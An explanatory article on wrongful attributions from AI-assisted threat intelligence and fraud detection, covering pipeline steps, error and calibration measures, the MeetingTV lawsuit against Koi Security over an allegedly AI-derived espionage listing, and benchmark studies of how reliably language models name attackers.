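# False Accusations from AI-Assisted Threat Intelligence and Fraud Detection

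## What is a false attribution, and where does AI come in?

A false attribution is a claim that ties a person or organisation to wrongdoing they did not commit. A security firm makes one when it lists an innocent company's web address in a report on foreign spies. A bank can make one implicitly by freezing an honest customer's account. Such claims come mainly from threat intelligence and fraud detection. Threat intelligence is the collection and analysis of information about attackers, which firms publish as reports or send to customers as data feeds. Fraud detection sorts payments, accounts and benefit claims by how likely each is to be fraudulent.

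Fixed rules and statistical models have done part of this work for decades. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can read, summarise and write it, are newer. Vendors now also sell agents, which are LLMs that call other tools and work through a task in many steps. People still make a large share of the decisions, so a wrong accusation blamed on an "AI system" may come from a crude rule or a tired analyst.

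The base rate is the share of guilty cases in the whole population examined. If 5 payments in 1,000 are fraudulent, the base rate is 0.5%. A flag marks a case as suspicious, and a false positive is an innocent case that has been flagged. The false positive rate is the share of all innocent cases that are flagged, so a filter that stops 20 of 1,000 honest customers has a rate of 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are guilty, so if 8 of 10 flagged files are malware, precision is 0.8. When guilt is rare, precision can be poor even if the false positive rate is low. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches results. An analyst who claims to be 80% sure ten times and is right eight times is well calibrated.

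### From a log file to a block

Security analysts begin by running a suspect program on an isolated test machine, called a sandbox, and recording every file, setting and network address it touches, or by collecting logs from a network under attack. From these records they pick out technical traces that they take as signs of an attack, such as a domain, an IP address or a file fingerprint. These are called indicators. They are hard to pick out because the attacker's traces are mixed with thousands left by the operating system and the victim's own staff.

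Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, asked 18 practitioners at five organisations how they mainly produce threat intelligence. Fifteen use scripts, 13 work by hand, 5 use machine learning and 3 use LLMs. The sample is small, but it suggests that routine threat intelligence work is less automated than the marketing implies.

The same researchers then compared three LLMs (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2) with two fixed rules of the kind that standard extraction tools use, on 45 sandbox reports containing 1,472 genuine indicators. A rule that reports everything in the log included 15,019 harmless items, for a precision of 0.09. A stricter rule, which reports only what the program created or changed, reached 0.41. The LLMs reached between 0.51 and 0.78, but they found only 25 to 31% of the genuine indicators because they picked values that looked malicious and skipped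 ordinary-looking ones. On this evidence, an LLM wrongly flags fewer harmless files and addresses than the rule it would replace, though at the lowest precision, 0.51, about half of what it reports is still wrong.

Other tools start from published reports. *LANCE*, the tool in *Revealing the True Indicators* (2025), uses a division of labour common in this literature. Fixed text patterns extract everything shaped like an address or a fingerprint, an LLM marks each item as an indicator or not, and a person checks. *TagZilla* (Gomez and Caballero, 2026) ran an LLM-based tagger over 765 threat reports, and the tagger classed about a fifth of the 20,239 candidate items as benign. These were addresses of victims, researchers or ordinary services mentioned in the reports. Without the marking step, copying every address from such reports into a blocklist, a list of things that security products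 refuse or warn about, will block many bystanders.

Agents also classify whole files. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a prototype that reverse-engineers a program with standard tools, keeps a log of evidence and issues a verdict without human help. On nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems could not classify, it had a precision of 0.89 and a false positive rate of 4%, and it detected about a quarter of the malware. Microsoft reports that in one case its evidence was strong enough to justify automatic blocking. Koi, a security firm, advertises an "LLM-first risk engine" that reads the code of browser extensions and other software, looks into the publisher, and assigns a risk score.

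Next, analysts translate what they saw into techniques, the methods an attacker uses, usually with labels from the public MITRE ATT&CK database. LLMs are much better at this than fixed detection rules. In tests by Vasan and colleagues, they scored 0.71 to 0.72 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with completeness, against 0.16 for the rules. However, they also listed techniques that the report gave no evidence for, which can make two unrelated attacks look alike. Analysts then gather similar events into a cluster. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, normally wants at least two related events before it forms a cluster, for instance two banks that received the same malicious file.

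A cluster is still anonymous. The large vendors describe the most human control at the next step, tying the cluster to a threat actor (the person, group or state that analysts hold responsible). Unit 42 watches a cluster for at least six months before treating it as the work of a single group, and gives it a proper name only on high confidence from several reliable sources. Microsoft likewise keeps a temporary label until it has high confidence about who is behind the activity. Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes a review board at Trend Micro that tests rival explanations before it approves a name.

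Customers can now get the name of a threat actor much faster. Google made its threat-intelligence agents generally available in February 2026 (Google Threat Intelligence, 2026). *Operationalizing Google Agentic Threat Intelligence* (Brubaker and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a session in which an analyst submits a file fingerprint, learns that the file is the malware Qakbot, asks which threat actor ran the campaign, and finishes with a list of domains to look for. The agent may often only be retrieving an attribution that Google's analysts made earlier, which is far safer than making a new one, but the description gives no error rates for either.

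The findings then go out as prose for readers and as structured files for machines. LLMs can write both, and a wrong link can pass unnoticed at this stage. Vasan and colleagues had the three models convert analysts' findings into STIX, the standard format for exchanging threat data. Every file passed the format check, but GLM 5.2 drew 73 connections between programs, techniques and file fingerprints where 38 were correct, and GPT-5.5 drew 67. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that researchers had covered collection and analysis well but neglected verification and reporting. It recommends that analysts keep responsibility for verification and reporting.

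The last step needs no analyst. Vasan and colleagues note that recipients use shared indicators as blocklists, so a harmless address raises false alarms at every organisation that loads it, whereas missing a malicious one loses a single chance of detection. Feeds also pass between products. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence listed new connections to CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Mimecast and Amazon's GuardDuty, among others. Browsers make some of these decisions while a page loads. When a page shows signs of a fake technical-support scam, Google's Chrome passes its contents to a small LLM on the user's computer, which extracts signals such as the page's purpose. Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous sites, combines these with other data and makes the final decision.

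### From a record to a stopped payment

Fraud detection starts from records the institution already holds, such as payments, logins, addresses and claims. Software turns these records into features, which are numbers that summarise behaviour. *SR-Fraud* (2026), which presents an LLM agent for reviewing payments, gives typical features: the shortest and median gaps between a user's recent transactions, and the number of transactions in the last 10 and 30 minutes.

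Fraud detection systems use the features to compute a fraud score, a number that ranks a person, account or payment by the estimated likelihood of fraud. Commercial systems combine several methods to do this. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025) describes how the payments company Adyen combines fixed limits on amount and frequency with models that it retrains continuously. In *SR-Fraud*, an LLM receives up to 15 earlier transactions along with the features and outputs a score from 1 (allow) to 5 (block). If the output contains no readable score, the payment goes through, so this failure can't block an honest customer's payment.

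*SR-Fraud* instructs its model to define fraud as a payment the user is likely to dispute, so its score predicts a complaint. In most stolen-card cases the account holder is the presumed victim, so refusing the payment accuses nobody in particular. The score becomes a claim about the customer when a bank uses it to close the account or an agency uses it to stop a benefit.

A threshold turns the score into an action. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) sets out the usual scheme with a score S between 0 and 1 and two cut-offs, λL and λH:

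- approve if S ≤ λL
- send to a person if λL < S < λH
- block if S ≥ λH

When the institution chooses the cut-offs, it also chooses how many mistakes it will accept. For automatic blocks, the error in this scheme is the probability that a payment is honest given that S ≥ λH, which is 1 minus the precision of the block. Raising λH blocks fewer honest customers but lets more fraud past the automatic block. Khaleghpour and McKinney (2026), in *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks*, argue that the cut-off should depend on how many alerts investigators can handle and how much risk the institution will accept. Two honest customers with the same score may therefore be treated differently at different banks.

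Human reviewers can wrongly refuse more legitimate payments than automatic blocks do. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulation of instant payments, one policy wrongly refused about 404 legitimate transfers over 20 simulated days. The score rule refused 43 of them and the analysts refused 361. With half the analyst capacity, the total fell to 127 because fewer alerts reached a person. The simulation assumes how accurate the analysts are, so the ratio is not an estimate for any real bank. But it does show that human review is a weak defence of a decision unless someone has measured how accurate the reviewers are. Some systems have no human review in ordinary cases. For example, Forter, a fraud-prevention company, approves or declines purchases in under a second.

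### Four ways to accuse the wrong party

The examples in this part are invented.

Wrong identity means mistaking one person for another. For example, a lender's software might match a loan application from Ana Silva, a teacher, to the record of another Ana Silva with the same birth date who once used forged payslips. The forgery happened, but the teacher had nothing to do with it.

In a wrong link, a system mistakes an incidental connection for involvement. For example, a bakery rents space on a server where another tenant runs a page that steals passwords. A feed lists the server's IP address, and both sites become unreachable. Hilt reports that Trend Micro's method always gives a single IP address a low initial evidence score because unrelated operations reuse and rent the same addresses. Gomez and Caballero assign ownership to whoever controls the use of the address. The domain blogspot.com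 belongs to Google and is benign, but a user's page under it may be malicious. A system that ignores this distinction will blame the host or its other users for that page.

A system can also identify the right person and get the facts right but mistake the purpose, an error called wrong intent. For example, after a flood, a man sends ten transfers in an hour to relatives he has never paid before, and his bank's model flags them as money laundering. The same error can occur in security because intruders often use the same remote-control programs as legitimate administrators. The STIX format therefore has separate categories for tools and malware. In tests by Vasan and colleagues, three LLMs sorted 19 of 21 programs correctly.

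A wrong-actor attribution blames the wrong party for a real crime. For example, a security firm might blame a group in one country for shutting down a hospital's computers because it recognises the malware, when the actual culprits bought the same malware from the same seller. Some attackers cause such mistakes deliberately by planting another group's traces, which analysts call a false flag. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) treats spotting false flags as a separate attribution task, alongside matching techniques to known actors and checking whether infrastructure recurs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) points out that a model trained to recognise only a fixed set of groups will assign a new group's attack to one of them.

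### Flag, accusation and sanction

A flag records a suspicion before anyone has decided whether the suspicion is right. An accusation tells somebody that a particular party did wrong. A sanction penalizes a party, for example by blocking its website, freezing its account or stopping its benefits. In court, the accusation comes first, then the decision, then the sanction. Automated systems can go straight from flag to sanction without stating an accusation, which leaves onlookers to infer one.

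Web blocking shows how little inference a false attribution takes. Chrome may show visitors a red page headed "Dangerous site", as Google's *Manage warnings about unsafe sites* explains. The wording behind such warnings is often careful. Google Cloud's *User warnings* prescribes phrases like "appears to contain malicious code" and "may contain malware". But the warning names a real business and appears before customers reach its site, and few of them will weigh the word "may". Some warnings don't start from any finding about the owner's conduct. Chromium's *“Lookalike” Warnings in Google Chrome* describes a browser check that can show a full-page warning because a site's address resembles a popular one.

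A less public block works in a similar way. A customer whose office network refuses a supplier's site, or a shop assistant who sees a card declined, receives no statement that anyone could quote or rebut, but still has a reason to take their business elsewhere.

Whether a listing amounts to an accusation is now being litigated. Koi's December 2025 report on a Chinese hacking operation listed a domain of the videoconferencing company MeetingTV among its indicators. Calcalist wrote that the listing in effect marked the company as part of the operation. Koi says the report never accused MeetingTV of being the threat actor, according to Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026). Koi removed the domain in February 2026, but MeetingTV's chief executive says security products kept blocking the company's infrastructure.

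## What happened between MeetingTV and Koi Security?

MeetingTV is an American startup run by Michael Robertson. It offers video meetings, webinars and a recording service called Zoomcorder. The dispute began with Koi's research into browser extensions, small programs that people add to a web browser.

### From one domain to Chinese espionage

On 30 December 2025 Koi published "DarkSpectre: Unmasking the Threat Actor Behind 8.8 Million Infected Browsers". According to The Hacker News' *DarkSpectre Browser Extension* (2025), Koi attributed three campaigns to a single Chinese threat actor, which it named DarkSpectre. ShadyPanda, the largest, had reached 5.6 million users with extensions that stole data and hijacked searches. GhostPoster, mostly on Firefox, committed advertising fraud. The third campaign, which Koi called the Zoom Stealer, was new. Its 18 extensions had 2.2 million users and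 worked as advertised, but also collected meeting links, passwords, topics and speakers' details.

Koi blamed a Chinese group because the attackers' servers were on Alibaba Cloud, some website registrations led to Hubei province, the code had comments in Chinese, and some of the fraud targeted Chinese shopping sites. The shopping fraud belonged to ShadyPanda, according to CyberInsider's *DarkSpectre extensions harvest meeting data from 2.2 million browsers*. A single Chrome extension, "Twitter X Video Downloader", tied the Zoom Stealer to DarkSpectre. Koi came across it while mapping ShadyPanda's servers, saw that it was sending out meeting data, and followed it to 17 more extensions.

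According to CyberInsider, the Zoom Stealer's operators hid behind legitimate-looking domains such as zoomcorder.com, "an actual recording service used as a front for the campaign's backend". Three links therefore connected MeetingTV to Chinese espionage: the domain to the Zoom Stealer, the Zoom Stealer to ShadyPanda, and ShadyPanda to China. Even excellent evidence from Koi for the last link would not support the first.

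### The blocks

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1587* (2026) dates the harm to 31 December, the day after publication, based on MeetingTV's allegation. MeetingTV says security vendors and internet providers labelled its domains as malware or as command-and-control servers, which attackers use to direct infected computers. *Palo Alto-Owned KOI Security Accused Of Publishing AI Hallucinated Findings* (Asokan, 2026) lists Verizon, Avast and Cloudflare among the companies that MeetingTV says blocked it. According to CTech's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error*, the complaint also mentions corporate firewalls and defence contractors, and claims that the blocking effectively destroyed the business.

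Robertson says that Koi never contacted him before publication and that he discovered the report only because of the blocks. According to Techzine's *Koi Security sued over alleged AI-generated report*, he approached several security firms, and one told him that its block relied on Koi's report. This is the most direct public evidence that the report caused a block, but it comes from Robertson and concerns one firm, which the coverage doesn't name.

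Other organisations quickly passed on Koi's findings. On 2 January 2026 the UAE Cyber Security Council's *DarkSpectre Browser Extension Threat Campaign* (2026) advised recipients to block known malicious domains and to circulate the advisory to their subsidiaries and partners. The Council wrote that it "has observed" the campaign, but its only reference is Koi's post. The indicators were in a separate file, so the advisory alone doesn't show that anybody blocked MeetingTV because of it. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware and threat actors, has an entry called *DarkSpectre* that also cites only Koi's report. An analyst who found the name DarkSpectre in all three places could easily mistake Koi's finding for three independent ones.

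### The correction and the lawsuit

MeetingTV asked Koi's leadership to update the report and to contact the vendors that had labelled its domains malicious. On 12 February, 44 days after publication, Koi removed one MeetingTV domain from the report. In an update quoted by Axios, Koi said the domain had "appeared in code analyzed during our investigation" but that it had found nothing connecting the domain to DarkSpectre or the group's servers. The domain was probably zoomcorder.com, since TechRadar's *'The false attributions were the direct product of Koi’s unsupervised reliance'* describes the change as the removal of references to Zoomcorder.

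On 18 March, MeetingTV sued Koi's American and Israeli companies and Koi's four founders, two of whom wrote the report, in a federal court in Southern California. It wants damages and a retraction. Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest security vendors, bought Koi in April for $400 million, and MeetingTV added it as a defendant in an amended complaint in May.

MeetingTV also links the error to the purchase. According to SC Media's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI hallucinations*, MeetingTV alleges that Koi published the report during acquisition talks to show off Wings, its AI analysis platform, and raise its own price. If true, this would have given Koi a reason to hurry, but it wouldn't explain how the domain got into the report. Palo Alto Networks points out that the report came out before it owned Koi.

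Koi moved to dismiss the original complaint in April, and Palo Alto Networks moved to dismiss around the end of June. Both argue, among other things, that the law protects security research as speech on a public issue. The June motion is the latest step reported in the press.

### Did AI make the mistake?

MeetingTV's theory is that Wings drew a false connection and Koi published it without enough human checking. Its main evidence is "Twitter X Video Downloader", the extension that linked the Zoom Stealer to the wider operation. MeetingTV says it repeatedly asked Koi for technical details and never got them. Some coverage says MeetingTV claims the extension does not exist. According to Axios, the amended complaint makes the narrower claim that the extension can't be identified among the IDs listed in Koi's report. MeetingTV argues that this could indicate an AI-generated error or another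 fundamental flaw in the analysis.

The narrower claim is easier to defend, because the list of 18 extensions has some close matches. The Hacker News reproduced the list with IDs, and it includes a Chrome extension called "X (Twitter) Video Downloader" and a Firefox one called "Twiter X Video Downloader". CyberInsider also reports that one extension led to 17 others, which makes 18, so the first one should be on the list. I think Koi's text most likely used a loose version of a listed name.

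A person writing in a hurry can mismatch a name as easily as a language model can, so a mismatched name is weak evidence of an AI hallucination.

Koi's correction is also evidence against the idea that an AI system invented the connection from nothing. If the update is accurate, the domain was in the code, and the mistake was to treat its presence as proof of involvement. Code can contain a domain because it sends stolen data there, but also because it monitors that site or links to it. The list of 18 also includes a "Zoomcoder Extension", one letter away from the name of MeetingTV's service. It could be MeetingTV's own product, an imitation or something unrelated, and The Hacker News doesn't name its publisher. Either an automated tool or an analyst could have mistaken the domain's presence for involvement.

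Koi uses AI to analyse extensions and other software, so the theory is plausible. But as of June 2026, Axios had found no direct evidence in MeetingTV's filings that AI produced the disputed finding, and Palo Alto Networks declined to answer Axios's questions about Koi's use of AI. Koi would have the records that could settle this, such as the output from Wings and the researchers' notes and drafts. In May, MeetingTV asked for an early exchange of evidence to prevent anyone from deleting or obscuring it.

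The complaint about human checking applies whether a person or an AI made the error. Koi withdrew the connection about six weeks after publishing it, and according to Robertson, nobody had asked MeetingTV about it beforehand. Asking the company might have exposed the error.

### Other reasons to block MeetingTV

CyberInsider's summary shows how Koi can deny calling MeetingTV the threat actor while MeetingTV reads the same listing as an accusation. A "front" may be a business that works with the attackers or a legitimate service whose operators don't know the attackers are hiding behind it. A firewall that imports the listed domain blocks it in either case.

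Koi also disputes that its report caused the blocks. It points to earlier online complaints about MeetingTV's platform and to research by Proofpoint, another security firm, that labelled MeetingTV malicious. Robertson told Axios that the dispute with Proofpoint was resolved quickly.

People did complain about another Robertson business, WebinarTV, which records and publishes webinars. The two businesses overlap, since Asokan describes MeetingTV as an app that enables a webinar search engine, and Robertson describes WebinarTV as a search engine for webinars. In *Stolen Recording by webinartv.us*, a Zoom Community thread from October and November 2025, organisers objected that WebinarTV had published their sessions without permission. One wrote that the registration link had gone only to members. It isn't clear whether Koi means these complaints.

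WebinarTV faced more serious criticism in 2026. 404 Media's *WebinarTV Secretly Scraped Zoom Meetings of Anonymous Recovery Programs* reported that the site had posted addiction recovery meetings and support groups for people with chronic illness. CyberAlberta, a cybersecurity body in the Canadian province of Alberta, concluded that WebinarTV gets into meetings mainly through third-party browser extensions that expose meeting links. Hoodline reported this conclusion in *LA Nonprofits Outraged as WebinarTV Publishes ‘Private’ Zoom Sessions Online* (2026), which it labels as AI-assisted. Robertson rejected the criticism in a comment under Schneier on Security's *Company that Secretly Records and Publishes Zoom Meetings* (2026), writing that WebinarTV records only free public webinars, emails every host twice and lets hosts remove a recording with one click.

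These complaints may have given vendors their own reason to distrust Robertson's domains. They would also help explain why, by his account, some vendors told him that their enterprise customers would expect them to keep blocking, which is otherwise odd. But the criticism from 2026 can't explain blocks that began at the end of December. The best test would be a dated history of each vendor's label, which the press accounts don't include. Labels that appeared in the first days of January would point to Koi's report as the cause, and labels from before 30 December would point to something else.

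None of this shows that the link to DarkSpectre is real. Recording other people's webinars without their agreement may be a good reason to block a site, but it is a different accusation from taking part in Chinese espionage, and Koi has withdrawn its evidence for the espionage claim.

### What the correction repaired

Koi corrected its own page to say that it had no evidence of any connection, rather than silently deleting the domain or calling the evidence inconclusive. This gave MeetingTV something to show to vendors. By early June, nearly four months later, scans reviewed by Axios showed that some vendors had lowered their label for MeetingTV's domain from malicious to medium risk, which still warns people away, while others had not lowered it.

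The correction did not reach the copies on vendors' blocklists. Robertson says there are hundreds of lists and that he often can't tell which security company a given business or internet provider relies on. He asked many vendors to remove the wrong entries (delisting), and most either did not reply or told him they would keep blocking. MeetingTV had asked Koi to contact the vendors, which would have carried more weight than a request from the accused company. The coverage doesn't record whether Koi did.

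The accusation also remains in CyberInsider's news article, which still describes zoomcorder.com as a front for the campaign and doesn't mention the correction. A potential customer who looks up the service can therefore find the accusation without learning that it was withdrawn.

Koi's update also doesn't explain what caused the error, which matters to anyone still using the rest of the list. CircleID's *Divulging the DNS Secrets of DarkSpectre*, a post by the domain-data company WhoisXML API, reports that the company's own AI tool classed 8 of 15 domains taken from Koi's indicators as legitimate. Koi may still have been right to list them, because attackers use ordinary cloud services and break into legitimate websites. But blocking everything on the list could cut off bystanders, and the post doesn't name the eight domains.

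In an account reported after Palo Alto Networks had bought Koi, Robertson said the company's products were still blocking MeetingTV. The company may have had other reasons for the block, but if not, the correction had not reached even the products of Koi's new owner.

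## How reliably can language models say who is behind an attack?

Besides listing MeetingTV's domain, Koi's report named a culprit, the Chinese group that Koi calls DarkSpectre. Only Koi knows how much AI contributed to that report, but researchers have tested directly how well LLMs name attackers. The candidates are usually the roughly 150 groups in MITRE's ATT&CK database, which records each group's names and the techniques it has used. Many groups have several names because security firms name them independently. APT28 and Fancy Bear, for example, are the same unit of Russian military intelligence. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled group that stays hidden in a network for a long time, often on behalf of a state.)

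Researchers use "attribution" for two different tasks. In extraction, the model reads a report that says who the attacker was and finds the name. In inference, the researchers blank out the name, or supply only a list of techniques, malware and addresses, and the model has to work out which group fits. Inference is harder and closer to what an analyst does after a new intrusion.

### Checking a model's confidence

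Researchers measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and results, in two main ways.

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), they sort the attributions into groups with similar confidence. In each group they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of attributions that were right. They drop the sign, weight each difference by the size of its group, and add up the results:

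ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of attributions in group k and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 200 attributions, 100 with 90% confidence and 100 with 60% confidence. If 60 of the first group and 50 of the second are right, the differences between confidence and accuracy are 0.30 and 0.10. Each group has half the weight, so the error is 0.20, which means the model's confidence is off by 20 percentage points on average.

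The Brier score treats each attribution separately:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in attribution i, and oᵢ is 1 if the attribution was right and 0 if it was wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81, so confident mistakes raise the score most. In the example, the sum is 60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81 + 50 × 0.16 + 50 × 0.36 = 59, and dividing by 200 gives 0.295. A perfect score is 0, and a model that put 50% on every answer would score 0.25. By this measure, an analyst would do better to give each of these attributions a 50% chance of being right than to believe the stated confidence.

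A model can do well on ECE and badly on the Brier score. The model in the example got 110 of its 200 attributions right. If it had given every one of them 55% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but that confidence figure would not help anyone tell a right attribution from a wrong one. Its Brier score would be 0.2475, hardly better than the coin toss. ECE also counts being 30 points overconfident the same as being 30 points underconfident, although only overconfidence pushes people towards accusing the wrong party.

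### Finding a name in a report

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 extracted information from 350 real reports about 86 groups. These models are old now, so the results don't show how well current tools perform. The study still matters because it is one of the few on threat intelligence that measured confidence as well as accuracy.

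Without any examples to learn from, the three models gave the right group for 87 to 89% of the reports. They did worse on other details. Precision was 0.72 to 0.77 for the campaign (the group together with the date its attack began), 0.67 to 0.72 for the software vulnerabilities the attackers used, and 0.53 to 0.68 for the way they got in. Mezzi and colleagues explain that long reports often mention other groups that have used the same methods, or other attacks by the same group, and the models mistake this background for the report's main subject.

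The paper also attributes earlier studies' better results to their shorter texts. Those studies reported precision of 0.83 to 0.89 on inputs averaging 18 to 106 words, compared with 0.76 in this paper on reports averaging 3,009 words. The studies differed in their tasks and models too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The paper's only like-for-like comparison is a single example. The model extracted everything correctly from one paragraph of a report, but when given the whole report, it returned more than one group and start date where there should have been one of each. The explanation is plausible, but one example can't show how much length matters.

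Mezzi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models by training them further on part of the same collection. This helped with some details, such as how the attackers got in, where Gemini's precision rose from 0.68 to 0.89. But precision on the group's name fell to 0.80 for Gemini and 0.68 for the other two models. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own reports therefore can't assume the model will get better at naming attackers.

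Calibration could be measured only for GPT-4o, the only one of the three models that gave access to the probability of each token, the word fragments from which a model builds its answer. The model's confidence in a name was the product of the probabilities of the name's tokens. Fine-tuning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.16 to 0.25 for group names, from 0.25 to 0.48 for campaigns, and from 0.19 to 0.35 when GPT-4o had to give a group's country from the group's name and a description. But it lowered the error for vulnerabilities found in the reports from 0.28 to 0.18.

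Overconfidence alone can't explain GPT-4o's calibration error on group names, although Mezzi and colleagues call the models overconfident. GPT-4o got 87% of the names right, so even if it had been completely certain every time, its average confidence would have been only 0.13 above its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16, so if both figures come from the same answers, some of its less confident answers were right more often than their confidence implied. An automatic system that kept only the confident names would have let some false ones through and discarded some true ones.

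The study's third criticism, that the models are inconsistent, has weaker support. Mezzi and colleagues ran each model ten times on the same input and computed confidence intervals for its scores. They report that the widest interval was 0.02 for extraction and 0.06 when the models had to answer from memory. These intervals are narrow, but a model's average score can stay stable even if its answers on individual reports change.

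In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Microsoft researchers Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two fine-tuned models on the daily work of the company's own analysts. These models were also old when the paper came out in March. Their precision was 0.69 to 0.88 for indicators but only 0.18 to 0.35 for techniques. The newer models that Vasan and colleagues tested did far better at techniques, although on different material.

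Chen and colleagues give an example of what they call a hallucinated indicator. The model reported a commit ID, a string that identifies one saved version of a program's source code, as the fingerprint of a malicious file. The string was in the article and looks like a fingerprint, so the model misread it rather than making it up. A security product that loads this "fingerprint" will probably never find a match, so the error mostly wastes time. The same kind of mistake with a domain could block a business. Koi's correction describes a similar error, involving a domain that was in the code but had no connection to the attackers.

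The models in *CyberThreat-Eval* were also better at explaining how an attack happened than at describing who did it. An LLM judge that agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time rated the accuracy of their explanations of the cause between 3.5 and 4.6 out of 5. For descriptions of the threat actor, GPT-4o scored 1.5 and the best models 3.7. Models also struggled with a related judgement in *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi, 2025), which asked eight of them to rate incidents as high, medium or low threats. Even after fine-tuning, their F1 scores against human experts' ratings were only 0.40 to 0.58.

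### Working out a missing name

Early results on inference varied widely. *CyLens* (2025), which introduced a family of LLMs specialised in threat intelligence, reported that GPT-4o named the right threat actor 40% of the time, while two CyLens models did so 80% and 84% of the time. The gap may be inflated because the developers were testing their own models against a general one.

*AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a stricter test. Rani and Shukla collected 2,229 reports from security firms and set aside 30 that appeared after the models' training ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. From those 30 they extracted only the techniques, indicators, malware, tools and dates. With web search switched off, the system searched the other 2,199 reports for similar material and then named a group. With GPT-4o it named the right group for 19 of the 30 reports, or 63%, and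 the right country for 26. Rani and Shukla counted a success if any of three attempts was right, so a single attempt would probably do worse.

In both mistakes that *AURA* describes, the system blamed a different group from the same country as the attacker. It named APT29 for an attack by APT28, both Russian, and Kimsuky for an attack by Lazarus, both North Korean. Rani and Shukla treat this as a sign of robustness, because the correct group was the system's second choice both times. That is a fair point for a government that wants to know which state to protest to, but an analyst who published the system's first choice would still have accused the wrong group.

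Wrong answers also came with persuasive reasons. *AURA* writes a justification for every attribution, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave them average marks of 8.9 out of 10 for fluency and 8.6 for informativeness. But the judge saw neither the evidence nor the right answer, so these marks don't measure whether the reasoning was sound. One justification cites phishing and the use of stolen accounts as reasons to blame APT29, then lists stolen accounts as a reason to suspect APT28 as well. A hurried reader could easily find this convincing, although the use of stolen accounts fits both suspects equally.

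Newer models do better. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* found that GPT-5 linked activity to the right threat actor with an accuracy of 0.89 when choosing from a set of candidates. That is easier than naming a group from scratch, and it assumes the real attacker is among the candidates. GPT-5 was less accurate at linking activity to the right campaign, at 0.71. Conflicting sources caused some of the failures. In one example, a system attributed the same incident to two groups, TA577 and TA551, because its source feeds conflicted.

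### Why one model scores 86% and 33%

Two common benchmarks in this field are CTI-Bench and AthenaBench. CTI-Bench gives a model threat reports in which a placeholder replaces the attacker's name, and the model has to supply the name. AthenaBench builds on CTI-Bench and, according to *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), keeps adding material from live sources such as ATT&CK. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues ran ten models on both benchmarks for *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (September 2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. The table shows the results for three of the ten models on the attribution questions.

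| Model | CTI-Bench, exact matches only | CTI-Bench, related groups also count | AthenaBench | CTI-Bench, common rules | AthenaBench, common rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 86% | 33% | 70% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 94% | 47% | 82% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 | 44% | 70% | 0% | 38% | 18% |

Somebody who wants to sell GPT-5.4 as an attribution tool could truthfully quote 86%, and a critic could truthfully quote 33%.

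Part of the difference comes from scoring. CTI-Bench has a strict rule that accepts only an exact match, and a lenient one that also accepts names connected to the right answer. Some of these names are aliases, such as Fancy Bear for APT28, and marking them wrong would count a correct answer as an error. Others belong to separate groups that have something in common with the right one. In one question the right answer was SideCopy and Llama 3.3 gave Transparent Tribe, which only the lenient rule accepted. For GPT-5.4, the choice of rule changed the result on 6 of the 50 questions.

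To guard against false accusations, a scoring rule should accept aliases but reject related groups, because blaming a related group still blames the wrong people. Berriche and colleagues used such a rule when they re-ran the tests with the same settings for every model. GPT-5.4 scored 70% on CTI-Bench and 30% on AthenaBench. Since both tests were scored under the same rules, most of the 40-point difference must come from the questions. AthenaBench may contain newer or vaguer cases that were not in the models' training data, but the audit doesn't test this explanation.

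Llama 3.3's rise from 0% to 18% on AthenaBench shows that a model can score badly without being wrong, because scoring software often fails to recognise answers in an unexpected format. The software can also inflate scores. In a CTI-Bench task on the causes of software vulnerabilities, Gemma 4 scored 100% because the software discarded every answer it couldn't read and scored only the remaining two of 1,000.

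Because GPT-5.4 answered only 50 questions, 37 of them correctly, its true accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 84%.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are very likely better at attributing attacks than the eight other models, since they beat them on both benchmarks under every scoring rule. The two benchmarks rank the other models quite differently. Specialising in security did not help. The four security models in the audit scored between 6% and 20% on CTI-Bench under the strict rule, far below what *CyLens* reported for its own models.

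A benchmark score doesn't give the chance that a particular accusation is right. The questions come from cases in which somebody had already named a culprit, while analysts in a real investigation don't know whether the attacker is in the database at all. The answer key is a published attribution, usually from a security firm, so a score of 74% means that the model agreed with the published answer 74% of the time. If that attribution is wrong, a model that repeats the mistake is marked correct. The questions also don't involve innocent companies, so the scores don't measure errors like the one MeetingTV alleges.

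### Confidence in newer models

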